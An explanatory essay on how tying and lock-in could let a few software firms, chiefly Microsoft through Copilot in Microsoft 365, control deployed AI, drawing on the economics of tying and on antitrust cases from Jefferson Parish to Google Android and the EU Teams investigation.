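# Tying and lock-in as routes to concentrated control over deployed AI

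## How AI reaches an organisation through its software, and who can change it

Tying means selling one product only on condition that the buyer also takes another. Lock-in occurs when leaving a supplier is so expensive or disruptive that a customer stays with one it would otherwise drop. Economists and competition authorities have studied both for decades, mainly for their effect on prices and rival sellers. Both now matter for artificial intelligence because much of the AI people use at work arrives inside software their employer already had, such as an office suite, a medical record system or a messaging platform. This raises a question of control as well as price, because a few software firms could end up deciding how AI behaves in the many organisations that depend on them, and when that behaviour changes.

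### One request, six layers

Suppose an employee of a British company misses a meeting and asks Copilot, the assistant in the company's Microsoft 365 office suite, to summarise it. This is an ordinary case, because the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator, estimated in its *Strategic Market Status Investigation into Microsoft’s business software ecosystem* (2026) that more than 20 million people in the country rely on Microsoft's software for their daily work.

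The request starts in an application, here Teams, Microsoft's program for meetings and chat. Microsoft writes Teams and decides what each update contains. The company's administrator, who manages the software, chooses from the settings Microsoft offers. Copilot in meetings has four: on, on with a saved transcript required, on with the transcript saved by default, and off. Copilot needs a transcript to summarise a meeting afterwards, but Microsoft at one point changed the default so that Copilot would run in meetings without saving one. According to itelio's *Microsoft Teams Copilot without transcription becomes default for meetings*, an IT company's copy of the notice, users then had to turn transcription on by hand if they wanted to question Copilot afterwards. Administrators who preferred the old default had to set the policy to another value and then back, presumably so that the system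 would count the old default as a deliberate choice. The employee could therefore ask for a summary and get nothing because of a setting that nobody in the company had picked.

The next step in the chain is Entra ID, Microsoft's sign-in software, which establishes who the employee is. The company sets the rules for which files and meetings that person may open, and Microsoft tells its customers that Copilot reaches only the data its user already has permission to see. The company therefore has more say here than anywhere else in the chain, although Microsoft owns the software.

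According to Microsoft's *What information does Copilot use to answer my prompt?*, Copilot draws on a company's emails, files, chats and meetings. The company owns this data, but Microsoft runs the service that stores it and the means of access to it. These include Microsoft Graph, an interface to the data kept in Microsoft 365, and the newer Work IQ, which gives Copilot context about the organisation's people, documents and conversations.

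The assistant is a separate layer from the model that writes the answer. Copilot adds relevant material from Graph to the employee's prompt before any model receives it, a step that Microsoft calls grounding. The material it selects can shape a summary as much as the choice of model does. Microsoft owns all of this software and changes it constantly. The 4 November 2026 entry in its running list of changes covers a single week. New features go to some of a customer's users before the rest, so two colleagues may be working with different versions of the assistant on the same day. If Copilot also searches the web, the query goes to Microsoft's search engine, Bing, under separate terms. For those searches, Microsoft acts as an independent data controller, the party legally responsible for how the data is used.

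A model writes text only at this stage. Microsoft runs some of OpenAI's models on its own cloud, Azure. OpenAI runs others itself, and Anthropic, another AI developer, supplies its Claude models. By July 2026 Microsoft had begun routing some features to its own models where cost or the location of data favoured it. Stan (2026), in *Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps*, reported this from a Bloomberg story, adding that OpenAI and Anthropic still handled most Copilot traffic. Microsoft was also testing its own transcription model in Teams. So the models behind both the transcript and the summary can change.

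Microsoft chooses among these models, and the administrator has a partial veto. On 9 July 2026 Microsoft (2026) gave administrators a new setting for the models that OpenAI runs itself. The setting was off at first, but Microsoft would turn it on fifteen days later for every eligible customer that had not refused. The OpenAI models that Microsoft runs on Azure stayed in Copilot whatever the administrator chose. *Claude goes on by default for UK Copilot users from 9 December* (Constantin, 2026), citing The Register, reports that Microsoft will similarly enable Claude from that date for UK organisations that have made no choice, and that Anthropic will process their data in the United States. Microsoft will respect most existing choices. However, if an organisation had allowed Claude only inside the Office applications, Microsoft will enable it for all users across Copilot because it is retiring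 the narrower option, according to *Microsoft 365 December 2026 Updates*, a guide from ChangePilot, a firm that tracks such changes for administrators. Microsoft also warns that some features are available only with Anthropic's models switched on.

The last layer is the cloud, the computers on which the model runs. The company contracts with Microsoft, and Anthropic works under that contract as a subprocessor, a third party that handles customer data on Microsoft's behalf. The computers may belong to yet another company. Berry (2026) noted in *Data Risks* in January that Claude requests went to data centres run mostly by Amazon and Google. A company can refuse Claude for all staff or for chosen groups, but it cannot choose which computers Claude runs on.

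The company owns its data, sets its permissions and can switch off some suppliers or the assistant altogether, but none of these controls lets it keep last month's version of Copilot for another month.

### Three ways to obtain AI

Copilot is AI built into a software suite. An organisation can also buy access to a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets its own software send text to the provider's computers and get an answer back. Or it can download a model with open weights, meaning that the developer has published the numbers that make up the trained model, and run it on machines it controls.

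| | Inside a suite | Through an API | In-house, from open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the model | The suite's owner or its suppliers | The model's developer or a cloud company | The organisation |
| Who decides when it changes | The suite's owner | The provider, though customers can often stay on a fixed version for a time | The organisation |
| What the organisation must supply | Licences and an administrator | Programmers and its own application | Hardware, engineers, security and its own application |
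| What replacing the model takes | A choice among the models the owner offers, or a new assistant | A new connection, revised prompts, fresh tests | A new installation, revised prompts, fresh tests |

Using a fixed version, as in the middle column, is called version pinning. It gives the customer time to test a replacement, but usually only until the provider retires the old model. Open weights remove that deadline because the developer can't alter the copy on a customer's machines. But if the model has a flaw, the organisation has to find the fix or install a better model itself. The advantage also disappears if the organisation pays a cloud company to host the open model, because the cloud company then decides which version it serves. The same Claude model can reach one firm inside Copilot and another through an API, and the two firms have quite different options when it changes.

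The three routes are less separate than they look in the table. In the example of the missed meeting, a company could run an excellent model on its own servers, but the model would still need the transcript, which is in Teams. Microsoft, as the suite's owner, sets the terms on which outside software gets access. In evidence to the CMA, an Anonymous Provider of AI Services (2026) complained that ordinary access through Graph does not appear to match what Copilot gets for reasoning about Teams meetings, and that the fuller route, Work IQ, requires a Copilot licence. A rival of Microsoft has an obvious interest in making that complaint, but if the complaint is right, a customer that picks another firm's AI may have to pay for Microsoft's as well.

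### The terms and the argument

A provider is a firm that supplies an AI system, or the software containing it, and can change it. In the meeting example, the provider is Microsoft, sometimes with Anthropic or OpenAI as a second provider supplying Microsoft. The customer organisation, which EU law calls the deployer, is the firm or public body that uses the AI in its work.

Bundling is looser than tying. The seller offers products together, often at a discount, whether or not buyers can get them separately. For example, Microsoft includes the web-based Copilot Chat with most of its business licences at no extra charge. A seller can also tie products through their design, without a contract clause, by building the second into the first or making it work better with the first than rival products do. Lawyers call this technical tying.

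A switching cost is the one-time cost, in money, time and risk, of moving to another provider, including the work of retraining staff, converting files and reconnecting security systems. A customer is locked in if it would leave were it not for these costs. An organisation that stays for twenty years because it likes the product is not locked in. Downstream control is a provider's power to change AI already in use when customers can neither refuse the change nor easily leave. Both conditions must hold, because a customer could otherwise avoid the change by refusing it or switching provider.

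With those terms the argument runs as follows.

1. Some work software is indispensable: a customer, or a rival seller whose product must connect to it, cannot do without it at reasonable cost.
2. The owners of that software tie their AI to it, or give their AI better access to it than rivals get.
3. Customer organisations therefore use the owner's AI, and then find it costly to leave.
4. The provider can change how that AI behaves without its customers' consent.
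5. So a few firms decide how much of the AI in use behaves, which weakens its safety and makes it harder for anyone else to oversee.

Premise 4 would be unremarkable alone, because nearly every online service changes while people are using it, and those who object go elsewhere. Premises 1 to 3 give a reason why users of this AI might object and stay. Without premise 4, they amount to a familiar competition complaint about prices and about rivals who never got a fair chance. The conclusion needs all four premises, and it also needs a small number of firms to own the software. If fifty firms each had captive customers, every customer would have the problem in premise 4, but no small group of firms would be deciding for everybody.

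"Without consent" is the phrase most open to dispute. In July, Microsoft gave administrators fifteen days' notice and a switch, and a defender can fairly say that an administrator who ignores both has agreed. That defence covers the arrival of a new model supplier. It is weaker for the company that chose the apps-only limit on Claude, which Microsoft is about to retire. It does not cover the weekly changes to the assistant itself, unless consent means being free to turn the whole assistant off.

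### The case on the other side

The main opposing view is that AI models are easy to swap and that customers want integration. Lamanna (2026), who runs Copilot at Microsoft, argued in *Bringing Claude models in Microsoft Copilot into the EU Data Boundary* that the best model for a task can change, and that customers gain from having several developers' models in one place under a single set of security and compliance rules. New models do arrive quickly. Microsoft was offering OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra in Copilot by 20 November 2026, according to its *Available today*. The CMA, which opened its investigation without assuming any wrongdoing, accepts that integration can bring real gains in security and performance, and that bundles can save customers money and trouble. On the opposing view, organisations use the AI in their suite because it already has their files and respects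 their permissions, and a provider that made it worse would lose them.

There is good evidence that models are easy to swap, but Microsoft does most of the swapping in Copilot. When it moved features from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to its own, its customers got a different model but still relied on Microsoft to provide it. That weakens the developers' hold on Microsoft, but it does not by itself weaken Microsoft's hold on the company with the missed meeting. The main cost of switching for that company is replacing the assistant, together with its access to the transcript, the calendar and the files.

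## Why a seller ties one product to another

A firm that owns an indispensable office suite can already charge a high price for it, so it is not obvious why the firm would also want customers to take its AI assistant. Since the 1950s, economists have debated why sellers tie products. The older answer, leverage theory, holds that a firm can use a monopoly in one market to take over a second. American courts condemned tying mainly on that ground, in a series of rulings that began with a patent case in 1917.

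### One monopoly, one profit

Scholars associated with the University of Chicago replied that the manoeuvre gains the monopolist nothing. Whinston (1989), in *Tying, Foreclosure, and Exclusion*, quotes the legal scholar Richard Posner's version of the argument, which uses punch cards, the paper cards that fed data to early computers. Suppose a user will pay $1 for a unit of computing, which takes one second of machine time and ten cards, and cards sell for 1 cent each on the open market. The computer's owner can charge 90 cents for the second. If it instead makes users buy its own cards at 10 cents each, the ten cards use up the whole dollar, so it must give the machine time away and again clears 90 cents after the cost of the cards.

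The same reasoning applies to an office suite. Suppose a customer values the suite at 30, and one more user costs the owner nothing. An assistant is useful only with the suite and costs 8 to supply, whoever makes it. The customer values the owner's assistant at 12. Several rivals make assistants that the customer values at 14, and competition among them keeps the price at 8.

If the owner sells the suite alone, the customer can add a rival's assistant for 8 and gain 6 from it. The customer needs the suite to get that gain, so the owner can charge 36. If the owner ties, the customer will pay 42 for the pair, the assistant costs 8, and the owner earns 34. Tying earns the owner 2 less because its assistant is worth 2 less to the customer than a rival's. The owner can match the profit from any tie of this kind by selling the products separately, with its assistant priced at cost and the suite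 at the rest of the bundle price, which here means 8 and 34. Customers who prefer a rival's assistant still have to buy the suite, so the owner is no worse off.

The Chicago writers therefore looked for other motives for tying. One was price discrimination, which means charging more to customers who value the product more. If a firm rents out a machine cheaply but overcharges for the cards used in it, its heaviest users pay the most. Rival card makers can survive this because they still sell to everyone else.

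The argument assumes that the customer has no other suite and no use for the assistant outside it, that rivals sell at cost and stay in business whatever happens, and that the market lasts only one year. Most later work on tying consists of dropping one of these assumptions and checking how much of the argument still holds.

### When a rival can be driven out

Whinston objected that the Chicago models assumed away what the courts had feared. If many firms make the tied product at a constant cost per unit, a tie can't change which firms are in that market. In his model, the rival has fixed costs that it must recover from its margin on each sale, so it quits if it loses enough customers.

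Fixed costs alone are not enough for leverage theory to hold. Whinston found that if the suite is essential to every use of the assistant, excluding the rival is never profitable because, as the Chicago school argued, a better assistant from another company makes the suite worth more. Exclusion can be profitable if customers have another suite they could use instead, even a poor one.

Suppose there is a free suite, worth 10 to the customer, that works with any separately sold assistant, and that a single rival with fixed costs makes the better assistant. The owner's suite is worth 30, so the owner can now charge only 20 for it. A better assistant adds the same value to both suites, so the owner cannot collect any of that added value. If the owner also sells its assistant at 8, the rival can charge 10 and earn 2 from each customer towards its fixed costs.

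If the owner ties the two products, it makes its margin on the suite only from customers who also take its assistant, so it has a reason to compete harder for them. The rival's best offer is to sell at cost to users of the free suite, which leaves the customer 16 better off. The owner can match that by selling its pair for 26, which earns it 18. This is less than the 20 it earned before the tie, but the rival sells nothing and eventually leaves. The owner can then raise the price of the pair to 32 and earn 24. The customer ends up 10 better off, down from 14 before the tie.

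Whinston called the middle step strategic foreclosure. The strategy works only if the rival believes the tie will last, since an owner that could untie at any time would be tempted to go back to earning 20. In his basic model, a tie that the seller can undo at will has no effect. Product design makes the commitment believable because redesign is expensive. His examples were accusations that IBM had built extra storage into its processors to shut out makers of add-on memory, and that Kodak had designed a new film and camera in a format that its competitors' products did not fit. Building an assistant into the code of a meetings program likewise commits the owner much more firmly than a price list does. Whinston also found, however, that tying can be profitable even without commitment when customers differ in how much they value the suite.

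He found a second exception, where the tied product has uses that do not involve the monopolist. His example was spare parts for people who already own the machine. By shutting the rival out of new sales, the monopolist may drive it out of the parts market too, and then charge more for parts. He concluded that customers usually lose from such exclusion, but that total welfare may rise or fall, partly because the rival's fixed costs are saved.

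### When the assistant could replace the suite

A tie can also defend the monopoly the seller already has. *The Strategic Use of Tying to Preserve and Create Market Power* (Carlton and Waldman, 2002) models a monopolist facing a rival that makes only the add-on today but could later make the main product too. Entering either market costs money, and the rival needs early sales of the add-on to make entry worthwhile. Tying takes those sales away, so the rival stays out of both markets and the monopolist keeps the main one. The European Commission relied on a theory of this type, known as defensive leveraging, in its Microsoft Teams case.

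This example uses the original numbers, with no free suite and several rivals selling at cost, but adds a second year. If the owner does not tie, there is a probability *p* that a rival's assistant will replace the suite by the second year, leaving the owner with no profit that year. Its expected profit over the two years is then 36 + 36(1 − *p*), or 72 − 36*p*. If it ties, and the tie removes the threat, it earns 34 each year, or 68 in total. Tying is more profitable when 68 is more than 72 − 36*p*, or when *p* is above one ninth (about 11%).

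The threshold is sensitive to the assumptions. If the tie only halves the danger, tying is worthwhile only if *p* is above about 21%. An owner that looks five years ahead, and would lose the last four, should tie once *p* reaches about 7%, even though the danger arises only once. So a firm with a long horizon might tie to guard against a threat it thinks will probably never arise.

The suite's owner can do this without writing a tie into the contract. In *How Economics Can Improve Antitrust Doctrine towards Tie-In Sales* (2005), Carlton and Waldman describe a "virtual tie", in which the seller cuts the price of the add-on towards zero and raises the price of the main product. In this example, the owner would charge 42 for the suite and give its assistant away. A rival's assistant is worth only 2 more to the customer and cannot sell for less than 8, so the customer would not buy it. Carlton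 and Waldman found that a virtual tie is sometimes, but not always, as effective as a real one.

The same two economists examined Microsoft's earlier products in *Tying, Upgrades, and Switching Costs in Durable-Goods Markets* (2005). They thought a successful rival web browser could have evolved into a substitute for Windows, so defending Windows was a plausible reason for building in Internet Explorer. Most other application programs had no such potential, but Microsoft bundled some of them too, which the economists explain by the sale of upgrades. A customer who buys a suite outright and starts with a rival's add-on will probably buy the add-on's next version from the rival as well, and the monopolist, having already sold the suite, cannot claim a share of that sale. If the monopolist ties its own add-on to the suite from the start, it secures the upgrade sale for itself.

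If the monopolist rents out the suite, it can raise next year's rent, and the Chicago result holds again. This matters here because a subscription such as Microsoft 365 is a form of renting. But the result fails once customers find it costly to change add-ons, because staying with a familiar assistant is then worth something extra, and only the firm that supplied it in the first year can offer that. This version of the theory is the closest to today's office software, though it applies only when the customer cannot add the rival's product to the tied one. When the customer can, tying in the model amounts to no more than giving the add-on away. A company can switch Copilot off and bring in another assistant, so this tie is reversible on paper, but less so if the other assistant cannot read the meeting transcript.

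### A bundle against a one-product rival

In *Bundling as an Entry Barrier*, Nalebuff (2004) studied how bundling by a firm with market power in two products affects a newcomer that sells only one of them. A simple example shows why bundling helps the incumbent. Suppose a suite is worth 20 to a customer and an assistant is worth 10, each is usable alone, and neither costs anything to supply. The incumbent sells the two together for 24, which leaves the customer 6 better off. A newcomer with an equally good assistant has to charge less than 4 to win the customer, and a newcomer with an equally good suite has to charge less than 14. To hold either newcomer to the same limit with separate prices, the incumbent would have to charge 4 for the assistant and 14 for the suite, and would collect 18 instead of 24.

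Bundles can also sort customers by what they will pay, but Nalebuff found that sellers gain much less from this than from keeping rivals out. A newcomer with both products, or two newcomers whose products work well together, can still compete with the bundle as a whole. The incumbent therefore has an interest in how well other firms' products connect to each other and to its own, which is a matter of design as much as price.

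### Ties that save money

Sellers often bundle products for reasons other than excluding rivals, as when shoes are sold in pairs. Bundling an AI assistant with other software could save customers work by giving them one contract, one bill, one set of permissions for security staff to check, and software that its maker has tested together. The same bundle can also strengthen the seller's market power. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group generally sceptical of intervention, notes in its white paper on AI competition that integration may raise quality and lower transaction costs, while regulators worry that it strengthens market power.

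Tying can also lower prices. Suppose 60 customers would take a suite and an assistant if they were free, and one drops out each time the combined price rises by 1. A single seller of both would charge 30, serve 30 customers and earn 900. If two separate monopolists sell them, each charges 20, because each ignores the sales the other loses when it raises its own price. Customers pay 40, only 20 of them buy, and the sellers earn 800 between them. Combining the products, or discounting them as a pair, removes the double margin, so customers pay less and the sellers earn more in total.

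This reason for tying applies only if the second seller has a margin to remove, and it is an open question whether this is true in AI. Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, modelled a developer with market power whose usage fees raise costs for every firm that builds on its models. A suite owner with its own models, as Microsoft now has for some Copilot features, would avoid those fees, but it would save little if models sell at close to cost.

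Efficiency explains why a seller would integrate two products better than it explains why the seller would force customers to take both. If building the assistant into the suite raised the assistant's worth from 12 to 15, customers would prefer it to the rivals' assistants, worth 14, without being forced, and the owner would earn 37 whether it tied or not. Efficiency justifies refusing to sell the suite alone only if the refusal itself saves money, for example by avoiding the cost of maintaining and supporting two versions. In the original example, a saving of more than 2 per customer would be enough.

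Carlton and Waldman, whose own work had helped show that tying can harm, recommended in their 2005 comment that a plausible efficiency should normally defeat a challenge to a physical tie. They argued that neither courts nor economists can measure the harms and benefits reliably, and that fear of a lawsuit might keep useful products from appearing. Their rule is reasonable for deciding whom to prosecute, but it is less useful for judging control. A customer whose supplier bundled an AI assistant with its software suite for good reasons is no better able to refuse later changes to the assistant than one whose supplier meant to crush a competitor.

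### How well the assumptions fit AI assistants

The Chicago argument's strongest claim is that rivals sell at cost. Narayanan and Kapur argue in *Up the Stack* (2026) that competition will push the price of running a model towards the cost of running it, because leading models behave much alike and routing tools make it easy to switch between them. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence Markets* (2026) describes an oligopoly with high entry costs, but the number of developers it counts as offering the best performance for the price rose from two to eight in three years, a faster increase than in most industries with large fixed costs.

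These facts concern models, but customers of an office suite buy assistants built on them. Narayanan and Kapur think products built on models are much harder to swap than the models themselves, and that AI developers are moving into such products for this reason. *Foundation Models and Generative AI Applications* (2025) likewise places the greatest danger of lock-in and foreclosure downstream, where models are combined with operating systems and software agents.

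Whinston's mechanism, in which the rival gives up competing, looks weak against the largest AI developers. OpenAI or Anthropic would lose sales if an office suite shut them out, but each has a large business outside it. *Three Strategic Bets on AI's Future*, a study of seven consumer assistants using app-store data from May 2023 to December 2025, did not find a winner-take-all market. *Contested Ground* (2025), a paper from the consultancy Charles River Associates, reports that business customers use several AI providers at once, probably because they remember being locked in before. Some of its authors have advised Microsoft. The mechanism is a much greater threat to a small firm that sells only, say, meeting summaries for one suite's users.

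A suite owner can get a similar effect without tying, by giving other firms' assistants worse access to the suite's data. If poor access cuts the value of the rivals' assistant from 14 to 11 in the original example, customers choose the owner's, which is worth 12. The owner earns 34, as it did from the tie, and again loses 2 in the short term, so it would need one of the same longer-term reasons to do this. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) formally models this behaviour by an AI provider that sells both a model and its own application, and derives the conditions under which it is profitable to shut out other applications by means other than price. The paper assumes a single dominant model provider but describes three major ones selling to businesses in April 2026, so it is better evidence of a possible incentive than of anyone's conduct.

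The remaining motive is to prevent displacement, and AI assistants fit Carlton and Waldman's model of it better than most of the applications that Microsoft bundled with Windows did. An assistant that can read files, draft documents, book meetings and send messages does some of what people use an office suite for. *Going Headless* (2026) analyses a firm whose agent takes in requests and sends them on to other programs, and which can change the tools its agent tries first even when every connection runs on an open protocol. The paper is about specialised AI companies, but an office suite would be in a similar position. If staff give their requests to another company's assistant, the suite becomes one of the tools that assistant uses, and the assistant's owner can replace it piece by piece.

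AI developers have already moved into their customers' markets elsewhere. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers* describes how Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, came to compete with Cursor, a coding application built largely on Anthropic's models. It also describes how shares in the information companies RELX and Thomson Reuters fell when investors saw that such entry might spread. The fall reflected investors' fears, and both companies are still selling their products. Narayanan and Kapur judge that offices are where AI developers are most vulnerable to established software firms, above all Microsoft.

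Nobody has measured *p* for an office suite. The owner acts on its own estimate, and one in nine would be enough if the tie worked perfectly. The tie probably would not, because a developer shut out of the suite can still reach the same employees through a browser, a phone or a programming tool. A half-effective tie would pay on these grounds alone only if the owner put *p* at 21% or more, which means taking the threat fairly seriously. A lower estimate would be enough if the owner also expected the tie to save on support or help sell its customers the next version.

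## How courts and regulators have judged tied software

Carlton and Waldman doubted that judges could reliably measure the harms and benefits of a tie. Judges have had to rule on ties anyway, and the best-known rulings of the past twenty-five years concern the web browser and media player that Microsoft built into Windows, and the search engine and browser that Google required on Android phones. A software owner can attach its AI to an indispensable product without breaking any law, so the second premise of the argument does not depend on how a court would rule. But the cases show how ties have affected customers, and how little may change after a complainant wins.

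### The American test

American courts judge most restraints on competition under the rule of reason, weighing harm against benefits case by case. They condemn a few practices per se, without any weighing. The Supreme Court had long treated tying as one of these, and in 1984 it set out what a plaintiff must prove for the per se rule to apply.

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Jefferson Parish Hospital Dist. No. 2 v. Hyde* concerned a hospital near New Orleans that had promised all its anaesthesia work to one firm. The hospital turned away an anaesthetist, Edwin Hyde, because of that contract. Hyde argued that the hospital was tying the firm's services to its operating rooms.

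To win, Hyde had to show that the hospital was selling two separate products. The justices looked at demand, considering whether enough buyers would choose an anaesthetist separately for separate sales to make sense. They thought so, since patients and surgeons often asked for a particular person. Hyde also had to show that the hospital had power over the tying product and used it to coerce patients into taking an anaesthetist they would otherwise have refused or found elsewhere. His case failed on this point because about 70% of the patients living in the parish went to other hospitals, so anyone who disliked the arrangement could use another hospital. Finally, the tie must affect a substantial volume of commerce. The U.S. Supreme Court noted that the appeals court had found the amount "not insubstantial". This threshold is low, and $60,800 was enough in a 1962 case about films licensed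 to television stations.

Four of the nine justices agreed that Hyde should lose but wanted to abandon the per se rule. They argued that courts had to examine markets and power before applying the rule, which meant doing much of the analysis the rule was meant to avoid.

An AI assistant bundled with an office suite would probably count as a separate product, because many firms sell assistants separately. Coercion is harder to establish. An employer that gets the assistant at no extra charge and can switch it off has arguably not been forced to buy anything, though the price of the suite may include the assistant.

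Courts once presumed that a seller with a patent on the tying product had market power. The Supreme Court ended that presumption in *Illinois Tool Works v. Independent Ink* (2006), which concerned a maker of patented printheads that required its customers to also buy its unpatented ink. Plaintiffs now need evidence about the market itself, such as the seller's share and the barriers to new competitors. By the same logic, owning the copyright in a program does not show that customers lack alternatives.

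The American ruling closest to the idea of lock-in is *Eastman Kodak v. Image Technical Services* (1992). Kodak faced strong competition in photocopiers. Small firms repaired its machines for less than Kodak charged, until Kodak restricted their supply of parts and owners who needed those parts had to buy repairs from Kodak. Kodak argued that it could not have power over parts because buyers who expected expensive repairs would choose another company's copier. The Supreme Court let the case proceed, reasoning that buyers may be unable to estimate what parts and service will cost over a machine's life, and that an owner who has already paid for a machine may accept higher repair prices rather than replace it. A jury later found against Kodak.

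Both of the Court's reasons fit AI in office software. A company that adopted Office 365 in 2016 could not have foreseen Copilot or its price. But lower courts have read *Kodak* narrowly. In *Epic Games v. Apple* (2023), a federal appeals court required plaintiffs who rely on this theory to show that customers did not generally know of the restriction when they made the original purchase. Companies renew office subscriptions every few years, so a supplier can argue that each renewal was a new purchase by a customer who knew about the assistant, though this argument is good only if the customer could realistically have left at renewal.

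### Windows and Internet Explorer

The US government and a group of states sued Microsoft in 1998, when more than 95% of personal computers with Intel-compatible processors ran Windows. Developers wrote programs for Windows because most people used it, and people chose Windows because it had the most programs. Netscape's Navigator browser threatened to break that cycle, because it ran on several operating systems and developers could write programs that relied on the browser instead of Windows. If enough did, people could change operating systems without losing their programs. Carlton and Waldman later modelled this threat.

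In *United States v. Microsoft Corp.*, the trial judge held that Microsoft had illegally tied its browser, Internet Explorer, to Windows, and ordered the company's breakup. In 2001, the D.C. Circuit cancelled the breakup, disqualified the judge for talking to the press while the case was pending, and sent the tying claim back to be decided again under the rule of reason.

It did so because the *Jefferson Parish* test for separate products depends on whether buyers used to want the second product separately. The first firm to build a new function into an operating system would therefore fail the test, even if customers preferred the result, because they had previously bought the function on its own. Other makers of operating systems also included browsers, which suggested that the combination had some real advantage. The court also thought judges had too little experience with platform software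 (software on which other firms' programs run) to assume that ties involving it usually do harm. It left the plaintiffs to prove that the harm from including Internet Explorer outweighed the benefits, without deciding the question itself.

The appeals court also ruled that the plaintiffs had failed to define a browser market or show barriers to entering it, and it barred them from relying on either when the tying claim returned to the trial court. The Justice Department dropped the claim in September 2001, so the trial court never weighed the tie's harms against its benefits.

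The appeals court's rule remained after the claim ended, and in *Epic v. Apple* the judges also applied the rule of reason to a tie involving a software platform. It is less clear whether the rule covers an office suite. Word and Teams are platforms in the sense that other firms' add-ins run inside them, but most people use them as applications. *An Antitrust Rule for Software Integration* defends an even more lenient approach, which the D.C. Circuit took in 1998 in an earlier dispute over a settlement with Microsoft. Under that approach, judges should accept a combined product if the company can plausibly point to a benefit that customers could not get by combining the parts themselves.

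Microsoft still lost on the broader charge that it had illegally maintained its Windows monopoly. The court went through its conduct item by item, and most of the findings survived. According to LexPlug's *United States v. Microsoft Corporation*, a brief of the case, they covered:

- licence terms that restricted what computer makers could do with Windows, including removing Internet Explorer;
- the decision to leave Internet Explorer out of the Windows utility for removing programs, and to mix its code with that of the operating system;
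- exclusive deals with internet access providers and software companies, and a deal with Apple;
- efforts to undermine Java, a technology that let the same program run on different operating systems.

The findings on code and the removal utility matter most here because they concern product design, which American judges are usually reluctant to second-guess. Microsoft had offered no benefit from either design choice for the judges to weigh against the harm. Windows 98 also opened Internet Explorer in some situations even when the user had chosen a different browser. Microsoft gave technical reasons for this, the plaintiffs did not rebut them, and the judges found no violation.

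The court found it enough that Microsoft's conduct could reasonably have helped it keep its monopoly, and did not require proof that Navigator would have displaced Windows. If courts required proof that an excluded firm would probably have displaced the monopolist, they would miss ties meant to guard against unlikely threats.

The government then settled with Microsoft. The new judge, Kollar-Kotelly, only had to decide whether the settlement served the public interest. Her 2002 *Memorandum Opinion* approved nearly all of it. Computer makers gained the right to install rival browsers and hide Microsoft's, and other software firms gained information on how to connect to Windows. Microsoft did not have to remove Internet Explorer's code.

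### The European test, from Media Player to Android

Article 102 of the EU's main treaty forbids a dominant firm from abusing its position. The European Commission, which enforces the rule, applied it in 2004 to Microsoft, which sold Windows only with its own media player included. The Commission fined Microsoft €497 million, partly for a separate refusal to give rivals technical information, and ordered it to sell a version without the player. The General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, upheld the decision on the player in *Microsoft v Commission* (2007).

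The test from that case has five parts: the two products are separate, the firm is dominant in the market for the tying product, it does not let customers get that product without the tied one, the practice forecloses competition, and the firm has no objective justification for it. Microsoft argued that it made no separate charge for the player and that nobody had to use it, but the court held that customers had no choice because they could not get Windows without the player. Microsoft also argued that anybody could download a rival player. The court answered that a player present on nearly every new computer has an advantage that downloads cannot match, because firms that publish music and video would prepare their files for the player they knew everyone had.

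The European test is more favorable to a complaint about a bundled assistant than the American one, because a free product that users may ignore can still be an unlawful tie. But it is harder to satisfy than the per se rule in one respect, because the Commission had to show actual effects on competition rather than infer them from the tie alone.

In 2018 about 80% of smart mobile devices in Europe ran Google's Android. Google publishes Android's basic code for anyone to use, but phone makers that wanted the Play Store, where users get their apps, had to pre-install Google Search and, from August 2012, the Chrome browser. The Commission fined Google €4.34 billion. In 2022 the General Court applied the five-part test from 2007 and upheld the findings on tying. It annulled a finding about payments to phone makers for keeping rival search apps off a whole range of devices, and cut the fine to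 €4.125 billion.

The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, dismissed Google's appeal in full on 2 July 2026 and left the fine in place, according to its press notice *Google Android* (2026). Much of the court's reasoning in *Google LLC and Alphabet Inc v European Commission* (2026) is relevant to software that comes with a free extra.

Google's main defence was that phone makers could install rival apps beside its own and that users could download them easily and for free. The Commission accepted both points, but its case rested on status quo bias, the tendency of users to stay with what is already on the phone. Users did not download rival apps, or not on enough devices to matter. Google further limited choice by paying to exclude rival search apps, under agreements that covered at least half of the Android devices sold in Europe with Google's apps between 2011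 and 2016. The Court of Justice held that the Commission could consider those agreements as part of the context, even though it had not shown that all of them were unlawful.

Google also argued that people preferred its products. The Court did not require the Commission to separate the effect of quality from the effect of pre-installation. Once the Commission had shown that pre-installation distorted users' choices, Google had to prove that better quality explained them, and it had not done so. After this ruling, if an authority proves that a bundle distorts choice and nobody can tell whether customers use the bundled product because they like it, the company that bundled it will probably lose. The same would apply to the owner of an office suite.

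The ruling also made harm easier to prove. Authorities often test whether a practice could drive out a hypothetical rival that is just as efficient as the dominant firm. The Court held that this test makes little sense where network effects and other barriers may stop such a rival from ever appearing. It also held that the Commission does not always have to reconstruct what would have happened without the tie. The Court considers tying a departure from fair competition in principle, but an authority must still prove that the particular tie can exclude rivals. In *Google Android, the Final Chapter*, a commentary from the law firm Skadden, Batchelor, Terra and Leshev (2026) expect the ruling to make such cases easier to prove.

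Under the European approach, a dominant firm that must prove customers prefer its product may lose even when they do, because it can't separate their preference from the effect of the default. American judges have tried to avoid this risk. An authority that cares mainly about keeping markets open may accept it, but a court that fears discouraging useful integration, as the D.C. Circuit did, will want the complainant to carry more of the burden of proof.

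### Teams

The closest precedent for AI inside an office suite is a European case against Microsoft that ended in a deal. In 2020 Slack, a workplace messaging company, complained that Microsoft was including Teams by default in its Office 365 and Microsoft 365 suites. The European Commission opened an investigation in July 2023 and sent Microsoft formal objections in June 2024, after a second complaint by alfaview, a German video-meeting company. *Commission accepts commitments offered by Microsoft to address competition concerns* gives the Commission's preliminary view that Microsoft was dominant in online office applications and had tied Teams to them since at least April 2019, and that limits on how well rival tools worked with Outlook and Word added to Teams' advantage. The GW Competition & Innovation Lab's *The EU's Investigation Into Microsoft Teams* (2024) argued, from the little that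 was then public, that market data did not fit well with calling Office 365 dominant, and that a theory that the tie shielded Office had less to do with Teams than with Office itself.

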